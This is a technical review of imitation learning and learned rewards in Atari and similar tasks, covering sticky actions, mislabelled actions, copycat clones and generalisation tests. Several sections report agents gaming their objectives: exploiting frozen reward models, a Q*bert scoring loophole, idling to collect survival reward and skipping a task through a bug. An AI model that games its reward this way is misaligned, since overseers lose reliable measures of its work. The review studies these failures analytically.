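With the usual frame skip, a dataset stores the screen before the four frames, the action "left" and the screen after them as one entry. The figure ends where it began. A program inferring the action from the two screens would probably output "do nothing", which the agent did not choose and the emulator did not execute.

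"Left" is the right label for behavioural cloning, which should copy the player's decision, because the player chose left on seeing the figure at position 10. For a model that learns what each action does, the label is wrong for the first two frames, because that model needs the action the emulator executed. A dataset that served both purposes would need to store both the chosen and the executed actions.

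At ς = 0.25, the chosen and executed actions would differ on only about 8% of frames, even if an agent changed its action at every decision.

### What wrong labels may have cost one agent

In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues blamed wrong labels for a loss in score. Their agent, MEME, learns from the game's score without demonstrations, but one of its networks predicts the agent's actions from the screens and so learns which features of the screen the agent can control. MEME uses these features to calculate an extra reward for reaching scenes unlike earlier ones in the same episode.

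The scores below are scaled so that random play is 0% and average human play is 100%. The sticky runs had the noise in both training and testing.

| Result over 57 games | No sticky actions | Sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Frames needed to beat the human average in every game | 390 million | 505 million |
| Mean score after 200 million frames | 3,305% | 2,968% |
| Median score after 200 million frames | 848% | 831% |
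| Mean score after 1 billion frames | 4,087% | 3,463% |
| Median score after 1 billion frames | 1,185% | 1,074% |

After a billion frames, the mean was 15% lower and the median 9% lower with sticky actions. The difference in the mean is probably not due to chance, since the mean with sticky actions (3,463%) is well below the 95% confidence interval for the runs without them (3,723% to 4,445%).

Kapturowski and colleagues attributed the lower mean to corrupted labels in the action-prediction task. They said frame stacking makes this worse, because the executed action can vary within a stack. Their settings list only one frame per stack, so they may have meant the frames within a single frame skip. They hypothesised that the gap would be much smaller if sticky actions left the labels intact.

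A plausible explanation for MEME's lost score is that its action predictor was trained on recorded actions that sometimes differed from the ones the emulator executed. MEME receives its previous action as an input, which is nearly always the action the emulator might repeat, so missing that information is unlikely to explain the loss. But late actions may also make some games harder, and a few games with enormous scores can shift the mean substantially. An experimenter could test the explanation by keeping the noise in the game but training the action predictor on the executed actions. If the recorded actions caused the loss, most of the lost score should return.

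### Inferring actions from video

When a method infers a demonstrator's actions from video, this problem can arise in two places. The method often trains its action predictor on the agent's own play, where the labels record the actions the agent chose but the screens show the effects of the actions the emulator executed. If the demonstrator also played with sticky actions, even a perfect predictor would recover the executed actions rather than the ones the demonstrator chose.

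Suppose a demonstrator always switches from right to left at the edge of a platform, and the method infers an action for every frame. In a quarter of recordings, the character keeps going right for at least one more frame. A network trained on many recordings would still learn that left is the most common action there, but one trained on a single recording might learn to take the extra step. Each error replaces a new action with an old one, so the errors do not cancel out. A clone trained on the inferred actions would tend to react late, and the emulator would sometimes delay it further.

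DIIQN still learned well with sticky actions, so the problem does not prevent learning, at least in simple games where the agent also receives the score. The problem does not affect the YouTube agent, because its reward does not depend on the player's actions.

### How researchers record people's games

*The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (2017), a widely used collection of human play, depended on exact replay. Its creators gathered games from players online but stored only the emulator's initial state and each player's inputs, then rebuilt the screens later by playing the inputs back. They left out games that use a paddle controller because they could not repeat its noisy signal exactly. According to *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (2020), the dataset holds 4,284 episodes and about 17 million samples from five games.

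Rebuilding a game's screens by replaying the player's recorded actions would fail with sticky actions, because the emulator would make new random draws during playback and the screens would show a game that nobody had played. Storing the random seed would solve this. So would storing the actions the emulator executed and replaying them with stickiness off, although behavioural cloning would still need the actions the player chose.

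Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Atari-HEAD*, stored every screen together with the player's action, so their dataset does not depend on replay. It covers 117 hours of play by four people in 20 games. The researchers were worried about the mismatch between screens and actions caused by human reaction time, which is much larger than the one caused by sticky actions. People take about 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so at 60 frames a second a player's action responds to a screen from 15 to 18 frames earlier. In an example from Breakout, the player needs to move the paddle left but does so 17 frames late and misses the ball, so the recording pairs "left" with the wrong screen. Sticky actions delay a change of action by a third of a frame on average, about one-fiftieth as long.

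Zhang and colleagues removed this delay by making the game pause at every frame until the player acted. Players could hold down a key to run it continuously at 20 frames a second. They averaged 38,715 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with the 4,753 that many papers use as the human average. A network trained on games that people played at full speed learns from many mismatched pairs of frames and actions, even if the emulator never ignores an action.

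A newer dataset, *Atari Games Challenge* (2026), records the console's memory 30 times a second while 19 people play three games. This gives the state of the game without a replay, but the recording skips every other frame, so it could miss a one-frame delay.

### Behavioural cloning with sticky actions

In *How to Guide Your Learner*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested several imitation methods on six Atari games, all with sticky actions, using DQN agents as experts. One method was DAgger, in which the learner plays and the expert provides the action it would have taken at each screen the learner reaches. Their own method, AdapMen, lets the expert take over when the learner is about to make a serious mistake, and trains the learner on those moments.

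Behavioural cloning collapsed in most of the six games. DAgger did better, and AdapMen did best in five of them. In Q\*bert, only AdapMen learned anything useful from the expert.

Theory gives one reason to expect this order. Suppose a game has H decisions, each worth at most one point, and a clone disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's screens. One mistake can take the clone to unfamiliar screens, where it may go on failing until the end. Its total loss can therefore be as large as

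εH².

DAgger trains on the learner's own screens. If ε is the rate of disagreement there, its loss is at most

μεH,

where μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert plays the rest of the game. With H = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and μ = 5, DAgger loses at most 5 points, while cloning could lose all 1,000.

Sticky actions might make cloning worse, since each late action can take the clone to a state that isn't in the recordings. But they might also help, because an expert that plays with sticky actions has to recover from its own late moves, and the recordings will include examples of recovery. Liu and colleagues did not run a version without sticky actions, so their results do not show which effect is larger.

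They blamed the collapse on high-dimensional input, because cloning had done well in a driving simulator that supplies 259 numbers instead of a picture. But the driving task also differed in its actions, dynamics and expert. The Atari experts were also weak and erratic. The Q\*bert expert averaged 1,205 points with a standard deviation of 1,934, and the Pong expert averaged 5.7 out of a possible 21. An experimenter could isolate the effect of sticky actions by recording the same expert with and without them, then testing each clone under both conditions.

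### Copying the previous action

With sticky actions, the emulator may repeat the previous action, so a player has reason to keep track of it. It therefore seems sensible to give a clone the previous action as an input, which the MEME agent also receives.

A clone may simply copy the previous action. If the expert changes its action at one decision in ten, a clone that always repeats the previous action will match the expert on 90% of the recorded decisions, but it will never change its action when it plays.

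In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trained clones of a PPO expert on Pong, Enduro and Up'n Down. Some clones saw the ordinary screen, and others saw it with a small number in the corner that identified the previous action. Both kinds predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. In Pong, the clones that saw the number predicted better than the others but scored lower when they played, so an experimenter who checked only the predictions would have picked the worse player.

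*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) measures the effect. Across 20 Atari games, cloning performance fell by an average of 47.8% when the screens showed past actions. Displaying actions on the screen is artificial, but a clone can often infer the previous action from movement in the usual stack of frames. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

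Clones can also rely on other clues. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that a clone trained on ordinary Pong screens relied on the displayed score and played poorly. A clone trained with the score hidden played well whether or not the score was visible. The score may have helped the first clone to memorise the recorded games by showing its place in them, which doesn't help it hit the ball. The paper's remedy is to hide randomly chosen objects during training. In 27 games with the previous action shown on the screen, this raised the clones' mean score from 73% to 106% of the human average, and the median from 44% to 51%.

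De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to play with many different combinations of inputs hidden, then let it play the game to find out which combination scored best. In Pong, the chosen combination hid the number showing the previous action. In a game with sticky actions, however, hiding the previous action also removes some useful information. With a frame skip of four, this probably lowers the score only slightly, because a repeat seldom lasts more than a frame or two, whereas copying the previous action can halve the score.

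### Asking for a high score

Some imitation methods learn from good and bad games together. Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, trains a network on recorded games to predict each action from what came before and from the total reward that followed. To make the network play well, the user specifies a high total, and the network outputs the actions that usually preceded high totals in the recordings.

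Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that this approach can mistake luck for skill. In their example, a player chooses among three actions, and the recordings contain each equally often. One action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Among the recorded games that paid 1, the share that used this gamble is

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3.

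When the user asks for a reward of 1, the network therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, although never gambling would earn 1 every time. More data does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

In a deterministic game this cannot happen, because the same actions always earn the same score. Paster and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly tested these methods on deterministic or nearly deterministic tasks, including Atari games, where the fault is hard to see. They also proved that the method can reliably achieve a result only if knowing that result would not help predict the game's random events.

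The paper's solution, ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups that reflect what the player did but not how lucky they were. It then labels each game with its group's average score instead of the game's own score. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER succeeded in 81% of games and Decision Transformer in 57%. Training Decision Transformer on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve its results.

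Sticky actions can create the same problem in an Atari game. For example, a jump might earn 100 points if it starts on time and nothing if it starts late, while a safe route earns 90. Without sticky actions, the jump always works, and a network conditioned on a score of 100 correctly chooses it. At ς = 0.25, the jump fails a quarter of the time, so it earns 75 points on average. But every recording that earned 100 points contains a successful jump, so the network still jumps. Paster and colleagues did not test Atari games. In most Atari games a single late action matters much less, so sticky actions may usually lower the score only slightly.

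## Learned reward functions: what is memorised and how it is tested

An agent trained on people's choices of the better of two short Atari clips has no demonstration to replay, but memorisation can still affect both the agent and the reward model. Because the game repeats itself, the agent may settle into a fixed sequence of actions that happens to earn a high learned reward. The reward model may rely on something that accompanied good play in its training clips but has little to do with good play elsewhere.

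Turning on sticky actions for the finished agent tests its route directly, but is a weaker test of the reward model. Late actions lead to slightly unfamiliar screens, which the model may misjudge, but many of its possible errors are unrelated to timing. If the model rewards an agent for doing nothing, the agent can collect that reward at any stickiness, because repeating "do nothing" makes no difference. To find such errors, the experimenter has to compare the learned reward with the game's hidden score on new kinds of play, or train a new agent on the finished reward model and watch what it does.

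### From comparisons to a reward

Let R(A) be the sum of the numbers that a reward model gives to the screens in clip A, and R(B) the sum for clip B. The standard method treats the difference between the sums as a prediction about the person's choice:

P(A preferred) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the person's choice. For example, if R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1, the predicted probability of choosing A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. If they choose B, training lowers R(A) and raises R(B).

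The loss depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. If each clip has 25 screens, adding 0.1 to the reward of every screen raises both sums by 2.5 and leaves the loss unchanged. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't show whether an uneventful moment should earn slightly more or slightly less than zero. If an agent's episodes end when the game is over, a slightly positive reward encourages it to stay alive, while a slightly negative one encourages it to finish quickly.

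Paul Christiano and colleagues used this loss on Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their agent, a version of A3C, trained on the reward model while the model was still receiving new comparisons of clips of the agent's play. With about 5,500 comparisons, the agent scored about 20 points in Pong, where the maximum is 21, and 13,000 in Q\*bert, but nothing in Enduro.

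### Adding demonstrations

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined the comparisons with DQfD and its recordings of a person's games. It used nine games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Seaquest.

The agent first learns to imitate the recordings. An annotator then compares pairs of clips from the agent's games, each 25 decisions (about 1.7 seconds) long. The annotator can choose one clip, call them equal or discard the pair. The reward model trains on the answers, the agent trains on the reward model, and the cycle repeats 500 times, with 100,000 decisions of play in each round. The largest runs used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours. In most runs, a program replaced the human annotator and chose the clip with the higher game score. The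 comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's play.

Ibarz and colleagues painted over the score so that the reward model could not use it. They also hid the end of each game from the agent, so that it experienced one continuous episode. This removes the problem of the undetermined constant, because an agent whose episode never ends gains nothing from a bonus for surviving. It caused a different problem in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air. The agent never learned to surface, because the small penalty for losing a game was less than the reward it would miss by taking time away from shooting.

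The agents did better than imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro they also beat the human demonstrator. In Montezuma's Revenge they reached about 3,000 points, compared with 4,640 for DQfD trained on the real score and 33,220 for the average recording.

These scores don't show how well the agents would cope with delayed actions, because Ibarz and colleagues list no sticky actions among their settings and did not test the finished agents with added noise. The agents did have to handle some randomness, since each episode began with 0 to 90 no-ops, three times the usual range, and they took random actions 1% of the time after early training.

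In some early runs, the patch that hid the score was accidentally in a slightly different place in the recordings than on the agent's own screens. This mismatch reduced scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues tried to make the agent more tolerant by adding noise and regularisation during training, but every attempt badly hurt its performance. An agent that had learned what ladders and skulls do should not depend on a patch at the edge of the picture. The failure suggests that the agent used the recordings by recognising nearly identical screens, although the accident tested a change in appearance, not in timing.

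### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested the reward model separately. They took the final model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent seemed to have an advantage, since its reward came from a fully trained model from the start.

The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They did worse in these three games because they learned to maximise the model's predicted reward in ways that did not raise the real score. The training curves show the predicted reward rising while the real score collapsed.

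Only the agent's behaviour had changed. The emulator, the levels and the range of starting states were the same as before. The new behaviour took the agent to states where the reward model was wrong. Testing the original agents with sticky actions could have shown them to be perfectly robust without revealing these errors.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to imprecise timing in the reward model. Its total reward usually matched the game's score well over 1,000 decisions, but less closely over 25. In a hypothetical example, a model that rewards an agent for standing just in front of a key, as well as for taking it, would give almost the right total for a normal game but an unlimited total to an agent that stays there. If the model is still learning, an annotator soon sees clips of the agent standing still and marks them down. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance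 from such loopholes during normal training, but persistent ones only when the model was frozen.

The original scores therefore depended on the agent, the reward model and the annotator together, so they are weak evidence that the reward model alone had learned what the game rewards.

Human annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. They also penalised deaths in that game, although its score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes dropped a ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

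### T-REX and its baselines

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) collected all their comparisons before the agent began training. Their method, T-REX, therefore always trains its agent on a frozen reward model, the condition that caused the failures in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

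T-REX starts from 12 complete games, which Brown and colleagues took from a PPO agent at successive points early in its training and ranked by score. It trains the reward model on 6,000 pairs of clips from these games, each clip 50 to 100 observations long, to give a higher total reward to the clip from the better game. That clip never starts earlier in its game than the other clip does in its own. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than random pairing and suggested that it encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress.

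The score and the number of lives were hidden, along with other telling details in some games, such as the number of enemy ships left in Beam Rider. A new PPO agent then trained on the learned reward for 50 million frames. Each reported score is an average over 30 episodes, from the best of three training runs.

Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with two imitation methods. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) infers the demonstrator's actions from the screens and trains the agent to copy them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a network to distinguish the agent's play from the demonstrator's, and rewards the agent when that network classifies its play as the demonstrator's. The last column of the table comes from a follow-up by three of the same researchers. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and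 Niekum, 2019) trained PPO with a reward of 1 for every step the agent survived.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | Not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 | −5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 | 17,074 |
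| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 | 624 |

T-REX's agents beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, so they were not replaying the demonstrations. They may still have found better fixed sequences of actions, as the Brute did.

Its wins over BCO and GAIL are not very informative. BCO learned to infer actions from only 20,000 steps of random play, and both methods try to match the demonstrator, who played badly here. GAIL failed in Atari even with good demonstrations. Tucker, Gleave and Russell had already found in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) that a related adversarial method needed substantial changes to score any points in Enduro.

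The reward of 1 per step is a more demanding comparison, because it contains no information about the game. Agents trained on it scored higher than T-REX in Beam Rider and more than half as high in Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The two papers' experiments were similar but not identical, so small differences in score mean little. In Enduro and Seaquest, agents trained on the constant reward scored almost nothing, since they can survive indefinitely without playing. T-REX's reward model must have learned something useful about those two games, and probably about Breakout.

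### The Q\*bert score

T-REX's most striking result was in Q\*bert, where its agent averaged 32,345.8 points after learning from demonstrations that scored at most 800. This result is also the hardest to credit to the reward model. Brown and colleagues checked each model by comparing its predicted totals with real scores, including scores from games played much better than the demonstrations. The two agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but not in Q\*bert.

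Brown and colleagues found that the agent had learned a repeatable way to score by luring Coily, the snake that chases the player, into jumping off the edge of the pyramid. No demonstration contained this trick, so the reward model was never trained on a comparison that showed it was good. PPO found the trick while maximising a reward that tracked the score poorly.

Brown and colleagues also paid people online to rank the same demonstrations, and in Q\*bert only 75.9% of the labels agreed with the true scores. The agent trained on these worse labels averaged 66,082 points, twice as many as before. If the quality of the reward model had determined the score, worse labels should have lowered it. More likely, the score depended mainly on whether PPO came across a high-scoring trick and how long it could keep using it.

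In the follow-up, Brown, Goo and Niekum report a score of 22,543.8 in Q\*bert with a learned reward and attribute the score to "a known loophole" that allows nearly unlimited points. They exclude Q\*bert from their average improvement over the demonstrator.

It is unknown whether the Coily trick depends on exact timing. Brown and colleagues report no test of the trick under noise. They state that they used the PPO implementation in OpenAI Baselines with its default settings, but not whether they used sticky actions. Abeyta's independent reimplementation, *T-REX-IRL*, runs the same PPO software on the NoFrameskip-v4 version of Breakout, which has no sticky actions, so the original experiments probably had none either.

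At least one agent, the follow-up's Q\*bert agent, played games that varied. Its scores had a standard deviation of 7,434, so either the starts or the agent's own random choices differed between games. Even its worst game reached 7,675 points, far more than the demonstrator scored. Sticky actions would be a stronger test. A collapse in the score would show that the agent's way of exploiting the snake relied on precise timing. If the score stayed high, the exploit would be robust, but the reward model would still be a poor guide to Q\*bert.

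### Rewarding the passage of time

A reward model could mistakenly learn how far a game has progressed instead of how well someone is playing. The way T-REX chooses its pairs makes this error possible, but this is an inference, and Brown and colleagues did not test for it.

A reward model could work as a clock, giving each screen a reward of one thousandth of the number of steps since the start of the game. A 50-step clip that begins at step 100 of a poor game would then receive a total of 6.2, and one that begins at step 300 of a better game would receive 16.2. The model would correctly prefer the second clip, with a predicted probability above 99.99%. T-REX leaves out pairs in which the clip from the better game starts earlier, which are the pairs that would expose the clock. The clock therefore ranks every remaining pair correctly, except those whose clips start at the same step.

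The network's only input is four stacked frames, so it would have to infer the elapsed time from them. It could use missing bricks in Breakout or destroyed aliens in Space Invaders. A deterministic game also has subtler cues, because anything the player does not influence looks the same at step 300 of every game. Sticky actions would make cues that depend on the player's exact timing less reliable, but missing bricks would be as visible as before.

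Brown and colleagues blanked out small patches of the screen to see which ones changed the predicted reward. In Breakout, the remaining bricks had the most effect. In Space Invaders, the lowest-rated screen showed the very start of the game, and the highest-rated one showed all the aliens destroyed. A model that tracked progress would give the same results as one that recognised good play, because the two are correlated in these games. But in Beam Rider, the lowest-rated screen showed an enemy shot destroying the player's ship, which a model that tracked only elapsed time would not pick out.

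The danger of memorisation should be greatest where all demonstrations follow one route, as in Montezuma's Revenge. The YouTube agent used checkpoints designed to measure progress along such a route, and it performed well. T-REX was given 12 games played by novices, the best of which scored 2,600. It scored 0, so its reward model did not lead the agent along the demonstrators' path.

There is firmer evidence that learned reward functions can reward mere survival. Brown, Goo and Niekum found that their reward models often gave a small positive reward for staying alive, and that some agents then stayed at the start screen collecting it. To fix this, they added four recordings of doing nothing, ranked below all the others. They also worried that a step inherited from T-REX, which maps every reward into the range from 0 to 1, might be enough to produce good scores by itself because it makes the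 reward never negative. To check this, they ran the agent with a reward of 1 per step. Their learned rewards did better than this constant reward in every game except Pong.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) measured the effect using T-REX's demonstrations. Its method, Bayesian REX, finds many reward functions that fit the rankings and averages their predictions. Because it compares whole games, it can learn directly that better games lasted longer. The table compares a partly trained PPO agent with a policy that does nothing. The last column shows the predicted total reward divided by the number of steps.

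| Game | Policy | Real score | Steps | Predicted total | Predicted reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | PPO agent | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 0.019 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | 0.001 |
| Breakout | PPO agent | 41 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 0.014 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 0.006 |
| Seaquest | PPO agent | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 0.025 |
| Seaquest | Do nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 0.025 |

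In all three games, the policy that did nothing had a higher predicted total reward than the agent that played. In Beam Rider, the predicted reward per step was about 19 times higher for the agent that played, so the model did assign more reward to better play, and the idle policy had the higher total only because its episodes lasted so long. In Seaquest, the predicted reward per step was the same for both, so the total depended on little besides the length of the episode.

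The spread among the reward functions was a partial warning. In Beam Rider, the idle policy's predicted total at the fifth percentile was −1,557, which suggests that the rankings left its value uncertain. In Seaquest, the fifth-percentile total was still 842.5, far above that of any agent that played. Adding one idle game to the bottom of the Seaquest ranking lowered the average prediction for doing nothing to −321.7. In Breakout, adding two games, one idle and one very good, corrected the order.

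Game length also distorted predictions about human play in Space Invaders. A player who hid behind a barrier and never fired scored 0 points but received a higher predicted total than one who scored 315, because the hiding player's game lasted longer. When only the first 600 steps of each game were compared, the three highest-scoring games had the highest predicted totals. Comparing games over the same number of steps is therefore a simple check for this error, and it is still needed when noise is added to the emulator.

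### Accurate predictions and poor behaviour

Researchers often check a reward model on comparisons held out from its training. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that a learned reward can predict these held-out preferences well but still produce bad behaviour when an agent maximises it. They call this "reward misidentification".

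Tien and colleagues used three simulated robot tasks, not Atari games. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person or scratches a person's itch. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons and gave it all the information needed to infer the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
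|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave a higher total to the bad behaviour than to the policy trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the reward, not from the algorithm that optimised it. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward increased as the spoon moved further in that direction, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The held-out comparisons came from the same kind of attempts, so they contained hardly any examples of this mistake.

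The same weakness is probably worse in Atari reward models, although Tien and colleagues did not test any. Clips from a dozen games that all begin identically can be nearly the same, so a held-out clip may differ very little from a training clip. A model could therefore achieve high accuracy on held-out clips by memorising the training clips.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats this failure as a form of causal confusion, the same problem that led Pong agents trained by behavioural cloning to copy their previous action. In a separate kind of failure, the agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct throughout training. A correct reward model would therefore not guarantee a good agent, so the reward model and the agent need separate tests.

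Tien and colleagues also removed inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as the speeds of the arm's joints in Reacher. The robot's performance improved greatly, while accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only slightly. Hiding the score and lives on an Atari screen is a similar precaution, but it protects only against misleading cues the experimenter thought of.

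## Tests that change the game instead of the timing of actions

Sticky actions do not change a game's layout, objects, rules or goal, so an imitator can recover from every late jump and still be able to play only one level. Experimenters have to test it on a new level to find out whether it can cope with one. Researchers who have tested imitation this way have mostly used games other than Atari games.

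### Hard-Eight: a new arrangement in every episode

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, introduced Hard-Eight, eight tasks set in a simulated 3D world that the agent sees in first person. Each task requires a chain of steps that ends with collecting a large apple. In Baseball, the agent must find a bat, knock a ball off a tall stand, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and walk through to the apple. In seven of the eight tasks, the apple is the only positive reward.

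At the start of each Hard-Eight episode, the software picks a new position and direction for the agent. Depending on the task, it also changes the colours, materials, shapes and positions of objects. Gulcehre and colleagues wanted this variety because an agent that always starts in the same situation can succeed by tracking a demonstration, whereas no set of demonstrations can cover every case if the situation varies widely. They wrote that copying a demonstrator's actions would not be enough in Hard-Eight, in "sharp contrast" to Atari, and cited Ape-X DQfD as the Atari example. Copying can work in a deterministic game, but the description is less fair to Ape-X DQfD, which sometimes found faster routes than the demonstrator's.

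Three people recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. Gulcehre and colleagues then trained R2D3, an agent related to DQfD but with memory in its network. R2D3 needs memory because it sees only what is in front of it. The researchers compared it with behavioural cloning, R2D2 (R2D3 without demonstrations) and DQfD (R2D3 without memory).

| Method | Uses demonstrations | Practises in the task | Has a memory | Tasks learned (of 8) |
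|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| R2D2 | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| DQfD | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| R2D3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |

DQfD's failure is weak evidence that it memorises, because it also lacked the memory that these tasks require. Behavioural cloning had the same kind of network as R2D3, so its failure can't be due to a lack of memory. But Gulcehre and colleagues did not run a version with fixed rooms, and cloning might have failed there too, since a typical Baseball demonstration lasts about 490 frames and one mistake can ruin it.

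R2D3's success is better evidence of generalisation, because the agent faced a new arrangement in every episode. Much of its ability to handle new arrangements probably came from training for at least 10 billion steps on arrangements from the same generator that produced the test episodes. In four tasks, R2D3 did best when one training sequence in 256 came from a demonstration, compared with one in four for Ape-X DQfD. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that a higher proportion may make the agent overfit to the demonstrations.

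The demonstrations mainly guided R2D3's exploration. After half a billion steps of Baseball, its agents had not yet earned a reward in testing, but they were already picking up the bat, which R2D2's agents rarely touched. In another task, Push Blocks, the agent must push a block into a recess that contains a sensor of the same colour. After 12 billion steps, R2D3 had made progress at pushing blocks into the recess but had not yet learned to match the colours. If the sensor had been blue in every episode, an agent that always pushed the blue block would have appeared to match colours.

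R2D3 also beat the average demonstrator in four tasks. The main text and the appendix both list Baseball, Navigate Cubes and Wall Sensor, but differ on the fourth. The appendix lists Wall Sensor Stack, where the agent had found a bug that let it skip stacking the blocks. After Gulcehre and colleagues fixed the bug, the agent learned to stack them. In Throw Across, one of the two tasks that R2D3 failed, only 54% of the demonstrations succeeded. With 30 more demonstrations, R2D3 solved the task in every training run.

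### Labyrinth: separate mazes for training and testing

Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, complain that researchers test imitators on Atari under the same conditions they trained them in. They found a similar problem in other popular tests, even ones with random starts. In MountainCar, the player rocks a weak car back and forth until it can climb a hill. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one successful episode, which scored −106.45, and replayed its actions in 100 episodes with new starts. The replay averaged −104.87, above the −110 threshold for solving the task.

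They also tried a program much like the screen-matching one described earlier, this time in a simulated task called Hopper. At each step, it looked up the most similar recorded state and repeated the action the expert had taken there. It scored 3,530, against the expert's 3,536. The starts in these two tasks vary too little to expose either kind of memorisation.

Their alternative, Labyrinth, is a set of grid mazes. The agent sees each whole maze from above, so it has all the information it needs to work out a route. The software checks that no maze appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Moves always take effect at once, so the mazes differ in layout but not in timing.

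Gavenski and Rodrigues trained six imitation methods on shortest routes through 100 five-by-five mazes. Two of the methods, SQIL and IUPE, are new to this report. SQIL rewards the agent for behaving like the demonstrator, and IUPE infers missing actions as BCO does. The table shows how often each method reached the goal.

| Method | Training mazes | Same mazes, new start | Same mazes, new start and goal | Test mazes |
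|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 37% | 40% | 0% | 2% |
| DAgger | 57% | 62% | 0% | 4% |
| GAIL | 61% | 68% | 0% | 3% |
| BCO | 70% | 73% | 0% | 3% |
| SQIL | 4% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| IUPE | 75% | 80% | 0% | 5% |

All six methods did slightly better from new starting positions than from the original ones, but they almost never solved a new maze. Varying only the starting position would not have revealed this failure.

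However, the test scores make imitation look worse at generalising than it is. Behavioural cloning solved only 37% of the mazes it had trained on, so it had not learned even those. When Gavenski and Rodrigues trained it for ten times as long, it solved all the training mazes and 34% of the test mazes. With a larger network, it solved all the training mazes and 53% of the test mazes. The difference between 100% and 53% is a better measure of how much it depended on familiar mazes.

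Maze size also affects the gap between training and test results. In four-by-four mazes, cloning solved 34% of the training mazes and 37% of the test mazes. The demonstrations always ran from the lower left to the upper right, and a habit of moving up and right helps a lot in a small maze. When both the start and the goal moved, the six methods solved only 3% to 21% of these smaller mazes.

### Demonstrators who know less

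The demonstrator's way of playing also affects what a clone can learn. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, asked people to play two games from Procgen, a benchmark whose levels are generated by a program. In one, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. Some players saw the whole maze. Others, the "blindfolded" experts, saw only the area around the mouse and had to explore. The recordings stored the full picture in both cases, so the clones trained on the same kind of image.

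Each clone in the table learned from recordings of the same 100 mazes and then played new mazes, where finding the cheese earns 10 points.

| Demonstrators | Recordings | Recorded steps | Average score in new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the whole maze | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Saw the whole maze | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

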